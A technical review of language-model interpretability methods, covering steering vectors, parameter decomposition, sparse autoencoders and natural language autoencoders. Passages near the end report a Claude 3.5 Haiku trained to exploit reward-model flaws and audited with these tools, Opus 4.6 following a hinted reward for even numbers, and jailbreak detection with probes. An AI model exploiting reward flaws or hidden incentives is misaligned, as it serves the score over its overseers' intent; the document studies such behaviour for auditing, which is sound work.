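Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. So the model depends on the four massive activations, but they act as constants and don't carry information about the text. Setting them to zero, without any other test, might have suggested that they hold something vital about the input.

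The constants work through attention. From layer 3 onwards, most heads attend mostly to the tokens that hold the massive activations. The value vectors they collect from these tokens are nearly identical for every position and similar across texts, so each head adds roughly the same vector, as an explicit value bias would. Sun and colleagues suggest that models use the first token for this because every later position can attend to it, and punctuation because little meaning is lost by using it this way.

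If models build massive activations because they lack a bias, a model that is given one should not need to build them. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belonged to no token. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 trained in the same way, but did not develop massive activations. A third version, with an extra token at the start of the text instead, still developed them. A constant vector alone is probably not enough to prevent them, because the standard GPT-2 already has value biases. The extra key also lets a head vary how much of the constant it adds and how much it collects from the text, which an ordinary value bias can't do.

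The softmax bias in gpt-oss resembles this design with $v'$ set to zero, so it absorbs spare attention without adding a vector. Sun and colleagues tested their version only on a small GPT-2, so it is less certain that explicit biases remove massive activations from large models.

### A steering vector is a bias

If a researcher adds a steering vector $\alpha v$ after the same layer at every position, with the same $\alpha$ each time, the result is identical to adding $\alpha v$ to the output bias of that layer's MLP:

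$$h^{l} = m^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}(m^{l}) + b_{\mathrm{out}} + \alpha v$$

So anyone with access to the weights can build a constant steering vector into the model permanently by adding it to an output bias, or by adding a new bias vector if the model has none. This doesn't work when steering applies only to certain positions or when its strength depends on the text.

Steering with $v$ shifts the input of every later neuron by $\alpha\, v\cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}$, apart from the effect of rescaling. Suppose $v\cdot w^{\mathrm{in}} = 1$ for the neuron with a bias of −1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, its effective bias becomes −0.5, so it responds to either concept alone, and the model can act as if the other were also present. With $\alpha = 2$, the effective bias is 0.5, and the neuron is active even when both concepts are absent.

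Training only a model's biases, which add constant shifts, can be enough to adapt it to a new task. A method called BitFit does this, and also trains a new output layer if the task needs one. In Namazifar and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large adapted with BitFit correctly classified the sentiment of 95.8% of sentences. The weights that detect and combine concepts stayed the same, and the new biases only moved their thresholds.

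### Splitting weight matrices into simple parts

The neuron with two clean inputs is an idealisation. In a real model, a concept's direction usually runs across many neurons, and attention heads share work as well. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore tried to divide the weights into more natural units. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder:

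$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It measures how far the input $x$ points along $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. A single neuron's output weights already have this form, but a subcomponent can span many neurons or several attention heads. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

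A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, most of them meaningless. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents for any given token. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 to 1. The researchers then replace the matrix with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and train the decomposition so that the model's predictions stay the same for any choice of the multipliers $m_c$ in this range. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay as it is, while one with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with others.

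Testing every combination of subcomponents to remove is impossible, so the researchers try some at random and use an optimiser to search for those that damage the output most. This adversarial search catches errors that a simple ablation would miss. For example, if two subcomponents write opposite vectors that cancel out, removing both changes nothing and makes them look unimportant, but removing only one changes the output. The search also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data by using a separate subcomponent for every training text.

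Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding and unembedding. They made 38,912 subcomponents available across its 24 weight matrices, and the model used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one position. Runs with between half and four times as many available subcomponents used about the same number, so the count seems to reflect the model rather than how many subcomponents the researchers made available.

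The decomposition is still approximate. With every subcomponent switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72. Scaling each one by its estimated importance raised the loss to 2.99, a level the original model had reached with 9.4% of its training compute. The adversarial test was also much harder to pass when the search ran longer. After 20 steps, the search had found a combination that shifted the output by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. After 320 steps, the shift was 40.2. So some subcomponents that the method labels unimportant can greatly change the output in certain combinations.

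### How the parts combine "it" with "is"

Attention can combine two concepts at different positions, and VPD shows one case in detail. In the second layer, a query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and related verbs such as "seems". A key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they contribute

$$(v_q\cdot x_i)\,\big(u_q^{\top} R_{\tau}\, u_k\big)\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$. The outer factors measure how strongly each word is present, and the middle one depends only on the weights and the distance between the words. As in a gated neuron, the contribution is zero if either word is missing. The query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be", but it usually affects the output only after words like "it" or "there". The detector is crude, and often links "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

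Two attention layers can also work in sequence. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" in the second layer, where it helps trigger a query in the third layer that matches opening brackets. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP subcomponents, the probability of ">" fell to 0.046 and the model favoured other closing marks such as ")". The model still represented the need to close something, but had largely lost the information about which kind of bracket to use.

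### Predicting "her" after "princess"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction and traced how they influence one another. Two paths contribute most. One starts at "princess", where the first MLP writes a vector associated with women, and attention in the last layer copies this information to "lost". When the researchers removed the subcomponent that writes this information to "lost", the model's top prediction became "his". The other path starts at "lost", where MLP subcomponents detect a verb and promote pronouns that often follow one.

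Both paths add directly to the score of "her". No neuron has to detect "female" and "pronoun" together, because the sum gives "her" a higher score than words that fit only one of the two concepts. Neel Nanda's alternative explanation for two-hop answers uses the same kind of addition.

Six subcomponents were enough to reproduce the prediction. With only these switched on where the graph uses them, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, higher than in the intact model. But this set failed the adversarial test. When the search could switch on any of the other subcomponents, fully or partly, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents withstood the search much better, keeping the probability at 0.443. The other 144 presumably include many that suppress competing predictions.

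Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most methods for finding small circuits are never tested this way, so the parts they identify may be sufficient for an answer without being the whole computation. The stricter test, however, may count subcomponents that matter only in combinations that never occur in practice.

The circuit for "The prince lost" was similar, with 95 of the 150 subcomponents in the same places. Its six-part version seems less specific to men than the princess version is to women, because it predicted "his" even on the princess prompt. The model may therefore default to "his" unless something indicates a woman.

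### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent really reads one concept and writes another, changing its output vector should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced what it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. If $\hat u_o$ is the unembedding direction for "o", scaled to length one, the new matrix is

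$$W' = W - \big(u_c + \alpha\,\hat u_o\big)\,v_c^{\top}$$

This replaces the subcomponent's old output $u_c$ with $-\alpha\,\hat u_o$. On emoticons, $v_c\cdot x$ is negative for this subcomponent, so the minus sign makes the product raise the score of "o". One example uses $\alpha = 3$. For a colon in other contexts, $v_c\cdot x$ is near zero, so the edit should have little effect.

The hand edit worked, but ordinary training did better when it had enough data. The training method was LoRA, which learns a small matrix to add to the existing weights. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately picked a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents.

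*exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a later experiment on the same model that changed even less. It trained only the number that multiplies one subcomponent associated with German. Training on about four German tokens made the model's predictions of German text no better than random guessing, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens for the same result. The best multiplier was negative, so the subcomponent subtracted what it would normally write. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although the training had only protected English. Predictions of Italian got worse, apparently because the subcomponent is less specific to German than its label.

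The small data requirement is partly misleading because, according to the post, the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. The edit's selectivity is more interesting. A constant steering vector against German would be added to every sentence in every language, whereas the edited subcomponent's output scales with the amount of German it detects, so it does little when there is none. However, nobody has compared the two methods on this task.

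### From 67 million parameters to billions

*Interpreting language model parameters*, the developers' post announcing VPD, described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. In the first independent test on larger models, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*) applied VPD to one attention matrix from the middle of Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

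Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scored 57%. It ties every weight component to a feature of the model's activations and switches the component on only when that feature is active. Training then requires the active components to reproduce the output of that one matrix, instead of the final predictions of the whole model. For a matrix with input $x$, the reconstructed output is

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

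where $g_c$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. For the Qwen matrix, ASPD had 36,864 components, with 32 active per token on average.

To test whether the components could be used for editing, the researchers removed the ones that most affected a chosen feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. With VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random. Even with ASPD, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others, so the edit was far from specific to that feature.

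The comparison favours ASPD in some ways, because its developers ran both methods and used single matrices, whereas VPD was designed to divide up a whole model. They also dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results. ASPD's higher score doesn't show that its account of the weights is more faithful, since a component can be active on a coherent set of texts without being a part that the model uses. A version of the transcoder did about as well on Qwen, with 60%.

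Cao and colleagues decomposed only one whole model, the smallest GPT-2, into 442,368 components across 72 matrices. In one MLP, they found a component that reads features for NBC, ABC and Fox and passes its result to another that writes features for news in general. They also studied sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One attention head received information about the repeated name from two earlier heads that detect repetition in different ways. Removing one query component and one key component from that head's weights greatly weakened its attention to the repeated name.

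This leaves a large gap between the weights researchers can explain and the behaviour they want to explain. The best evidence that models chain facts and numbers comes from Haiku, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but no one has published a decomposition of those models' weights. The fully decomposed models are tiny and use ordinary neurons instead of the gated ones in most current models. The published results for Qwen-3-8B cover one of its hundreds of matrices, which is in an attention layer rather than an MLP.

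Another obstacle is that VPD and ASPD split up weight matrices, which are linear, but the ReLU neuron and the gated neuron combine concepts in the nonlinear step between two matrices. When Bushnaq and colleagues trace the path from "princess" to "her", they summarise each of these steps with a single number, the slope at that point. A slope describes the effect of a small change, so it can't distinguish a neuron that requires both inputs from one that merely adds them. The researchers have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside the nonlinearity, but their results are preliminary.

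## Isolating concepts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have fully decomposed the weights of only very small models, but they have decomposed the activations of large commercial ones. The best-known example is Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a direction in its residual stream that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strongly increased the model's activations along this direction, it began to describe itself as the bridge.

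### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues collected vectors from Sonnet's middle layer, trained an SAE to rebuild them from a dictionary of about 34 million directions, and looked at which texts activated individual entries most strongly. For one entry, essentially all the top texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, though the researchers had not searched for the bridge in particular. It was also the most active entry, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Japanese and Russian. The entry responded to images of the bridge too, even though they had trained the SAE only on text.

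The strongest examples make the entry look more specific to the bridge than it is. Weaker activations occurred on other bridges, tourist attractions and San Francisco landmarks. When Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activating texts on how well they fitted the label, texts with strong activations scored high and those with weak activations scored lower. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the entry is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because strong ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

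To test that influence, they clamped the entry, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $c$. If $f$ is the activation the text would normally produce and $d$ is the entry's direction, this changes the residual stream $h$ to

$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when $c$ was set to ten times the highest activation observed. In Anthropic's public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's answers kept mentioning the bridge whatever the question.

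A value that high never occurs in normal use, so the result shows only that later layers respond to the direction. Another entry provides better evidence about composition. It was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including one that did no adding itself but called another that did. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. So this entry represents an operation that the model had to infer from the code.

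### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes an activation for every entry $i$ in the dictionary. The second, the decoder, adds up the entries' directions $d_i$ in proportion to their activations:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot h + b_i\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each encoder unit works like the ReLU neuron in the previous section, with $b_i$ as its bias. Anthropic calls the entries features, which assumes that they match something the model represents. Other researchers call them latents to avoid that assumption.

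Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector. The second penalises activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each vector from thousands of small, meaningless contributions. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

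The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. If a vector contains one concept with strength $s$ and the dictionary has a matching direction of length one, the best activation minimises $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives

$$f = \max\big(0,\; s - \lambda/2\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and a concept of strength 0.1 gets an activation of 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active entries instead of their size.

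In Sonnet, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million in use. Coverage was incomplete even for common knowledge. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

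Rare concepts need larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens gets its own entry only when about a billion entries are in use. However, a dictionary can still capture a concept that has no entry of its own by combining other entries. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

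### Parts and wholes

A dictionary can therefore represent a combination of concepts with a single entry or with a separate entry for each concept, and the sparsity penalty affects which it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with an entry for each colour and each shape needs six entries, two of which activate for a blue square. Giving each combination its own entry takes nine, but a blue square then activates only one.

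Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, both present with strength 1. The parts dictionary incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. The wholes dictionary can use a single direction halfway between them with an activation of $\sqrt 2$, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, so an SAE with room for nine entries achieves a lower loss by merging the parts, even if the network never combines colour with shape.

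When an SAE has an entry for "blue square", the model may have computed a new concept from blue and square, as when it computes "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital". Or the model may represent blue and square separately, and the SAE has merged them. The entry looks the same in both cases, which is a serious problem for anyone using SAEs to study composition. Researchers therefore need to test whether later layers respond to the combination differently from how they respond to its parts.

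Leask and colleagues looked for merged entries in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild the first one's 49,152 decoder directions from 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. Many of the parts also resembled entries in small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, so the larger SAE had partly recombined what smaller ones contain.

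The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the list of parts leaves out a lot, some of which could be specific to Einstein. The result shows that the entry can be divided, but not that the model represents Einstein as just the sum of these parts.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary may also divide one entry into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million entries, two in a dictionary of four million, and eleven in the largest. If each narrower entry has a clear meaning, splitting mostly means that the larger dictionary represents the same concept in more detail.

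Larger dictionaries also add information. Leask and colleagues moved entries one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some entries made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there, but others improved it, including one for the phrase "make sure", which the smaller dictionary lacked. They concluded that SAEs don't yield canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and indivisible, because small dictionaries miss concepts and large ones contain entries that can be divided further. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

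Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B with an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The dictionary had a separate entry for "short", which signalled the first letter instead.

They confirmed this by removing the "short" entry, which damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other entry did. Removing the entry had almost no effect if they had already taken the "starts with S" direction out of it. Only a small part of the entry's direction pointed towards "starts with S", but the entry was about five times as active as the general entry would normally be, so it contributed a similar amount to that direction.

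This happens for the same reason as with the blue square. Because "short" always starts with S, one active entry that contains both directions incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two active entries. The general entry then has to switch off for "short", and its encoder can do this by giving that word a negative weight. In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

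Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A researcher who removed the "starts with S" entry and saw no change on "short" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of that word. Absorption could also keep an entry for deception from activating on a kind of deception that has its own entry.

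### Whether larger dictionaries settle down

Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that if a sparse dictionary describes a model's vectors exactly, and the data is varied enough, no other dictionary can describe them with fewer active entries. Any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. The proof doesn't apply to the colours and shapes because that data isn't varied enough. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" changed independently, a single "blue square" direction could no longer rebuild every blue square, and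 separate directions for colour and shape would describe the data better.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep the most common concepts and add rarer ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions. Some general entries disappeared at medium sizes and returned in the largest dictionaries alongside more specific ones.

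This weakens the claim that larger SAEs only keep splitting entries, but it doesn't refute Leask and colleagues. The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues stress that the sparsity has to suit the SAE's size. Agreement between SAEs shows that the entries are stable, but it doesn't show that the model uses them, because all the SAEs share a training objective and could share its biases.

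### Following a concept through the layers

A normal SAE covers one layer. To see where a concept first appears and where it disappears, researchers have to decide which entries in different layers represent the same thing. Because the layers share one residual stream, the simplest test is whether two entries have similar decoder directions.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs the entries of SAEs in neighbouring layers by comparing their weights, without running the model on any text. The matching worked best at an intermediate sparsity and became harder when more than 100 entries were active at once. One-to-one pairing also fails when two concepts merge into one or one splits into two, because at least one entry then has no correct partner.

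The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, avoids matching altogether. It reads several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one set of activations, with a separate direction for each entry in each layer:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l w_i^{l}\cdot h^{l} + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat h^{l} = b^{l} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{l}$$

If an entry's directions $d_i^{l}$ are close to zero before layer 10, long from layer 10 to layer 20 and short afterwards, the concept seems to appear at layer 10 and fade after layer 20. The same entry can represent the concept even if its direction rotates between layers. But the encoder reads late layers as well as early ones, so an entry may use information from layer 20 to help rebuild layer 10, which makes the concept seem to appear earlier than it does. A crosscoder shows which layers contain "Texas", "capital" and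 "Austin", but not that the first two caused the third. Transcoders are better suited to tracing that step because they imitate the computation itself.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) measured how long features last across the layers of a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2 to 3% of the features in any layer had a match in the next one, and 98% of the features in the first layer were present in three layers or fewer. Language models may behave differently. The figures may also exaggerate how fast features change, because two SAEs trained on the same layer learn partly different features if they start from different random values. Comparing two such SAEs would show how much of the mismatch comes from training.

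A concept can also lose its importance at one token position because attention has copied it to another. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention had moved information about the word's first letter from the word itself to the position where the model predicts the answer.

### Doubts about usefulness

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs help with a practical task: detecting harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). If SAE entries match the model's own concepts, a detector built from a few entries should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and work well on new kinds of jailbreak.

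An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream outperformed the SAE-based detectors. It was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. A detector based on a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data, and one based on about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

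Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original vectors, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. This is the most informative result, because it can't be due to choosing the wrong entries. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the SAE failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such concept and the probe combines many others. Their results, together with other groups' negative results on removing knowledge and on steering, led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

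*Position* (2025) replies that these failures all concern concepts that researchers already had in mind. A probe can use labelled examples of harmful requests to look for the direction that represents harmfulness, whereas an SAE has to find it without labels. SAEs may still be good at revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues' experience partly supports this. Their SAE revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they corrected this before running the tests.

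*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* weakens the reply a little, because it found that simple methods could detect such flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs could. It also found that adding SAEs to other detectors did not consistently improve detection. But finding a flaw with a simple method is easier once someone suspects the flaw exists. Research on SAEs has continued, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

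### Describing activations in words

An SAE outputs a list of active entries, and someone still has to work out what each entry means and how the entries relate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces ordinary text instead of a list. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a vector from the model under study and writes a description of it. The reconstructor then predicts the vector from that description alone.

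Both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers insert the vector $h$ into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into the estimate. If $z$ is the description, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

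where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received such vectors as input. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The summaries alone enabled the NLAs to explain about 30 to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60 to 80%.

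The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In five tests where the researchers could predict what a vector should contain, the descriptions became more informative with training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

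Researchers can also intervene by editing the text. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt a vector from each version, and used the difference to steer the model:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

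The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit may simply have made those words more likely, but a second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model gave even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't include any particular number.

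### Claims that the activation doesn't support

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False claims remained about equally common throughout training. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

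The training method helps explain why errors remain. Training does not penalize a false detail that the reconstructor ignores, and a wrong name from the right dynasty may even help by pointing to the right topic. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction worsened most when the deleted claim was true, less when it was false but related, and least when it was unrelated. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

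Such checks work only for claims about the text, which researchers can read for themselves. They can't directly check a claim about what the model suspects or intends. The verbalizer is a full language model, so its description could also include inferences that the original model never made. An SAE encoder has much less capacity to add inferences, because it applies only one linear step and a threshold.

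An auditing experiment shows both the strength of the method and this weakness. Researchers gave AI agents a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned of these flaws from invented documents about an Oxford study. With an NLA, some agents discovered the underlying cause without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the same documents. It may have recognised a hint in the vector and supplied some of the explanation from its own memory. This hardly matters for an audit, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what the vector contained.

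An NLA's output also depended on the layer it was trained on. Output from an NLA trained just before the midpoint of the model mentioned reward models, whereas output from one trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. This suggests that the general concept becomes less prominent as the model turns it into a specific action.

An NLA can't show which part of a vector led to a claim, or how the model computed that part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to form hypotheses and test them by other means. In one case, a faulty calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading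 the problem.

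## Single neurons as the unit of a concept

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this neuron to distinguish what activates a neuron from what the neuron promotes once active.

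One neuron promotes "John" in text about both password cracking and the Gospels. These topics have nothing obvious in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. An automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a negative multiple of its output vector, and adding this multiple promotes "John".

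The hacker's tool and the evangelist share only a name, and the neuron is in layer 28, near the end of a 32-layer model, where much of the computation goes into choosing the next token. The neuron may therefore represent a word to output rather than an intermediate concept, such as "Texas" when a model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

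Shone and Dunlap trace the move away from neurons to three observations. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One in Pythia, for example, was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The representation of a concept also seemed to change from layer to layer, so understanding a neuron in layer 10 would help little in understanding one in layer 20. Finally, facts seemed to be spread over so many neurons that nobody could locate where a model stores a given fact.

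Early attempts to label neurons went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Superposition explained these failures, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders to separate the concepts mixed together in neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives polysemanticity as the reason to look for other units.

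### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs wrongly used the coordinates of an MLP's output. Each coordinate sums contributions from all the neurons, so there is no particular reason for it to mean anything on its own. The nonlinearity, however, acts on each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to align with individual neurons.

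To test this, they looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B follow "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the two verbs. For a sentence $x$ and a version $x'$ with the other verb form, the importance of a neuron with activation $v$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

They computed the slope with the same simplifications as the R-lens, and also held the attention weights fixed. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit $C$, set all the others to their average activations, and measured

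$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every neuron averaged. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour without help from the rest. A second test removed the circuit and checked that the behaviour disappeared.

About 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, and a similar number of SAE features was needed to do the same. Circuits made from output coordinates had to be around a hundred times larger than those made from neurons.

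Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups previously found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the top answer.

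One "say a capital" neuron had a surprisingly large effect. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, multiplying its activation by a value between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state is the intermediate concept in these questions, so this is the result one would expect if the intervention had disrupted only the second hop, from state to capital.

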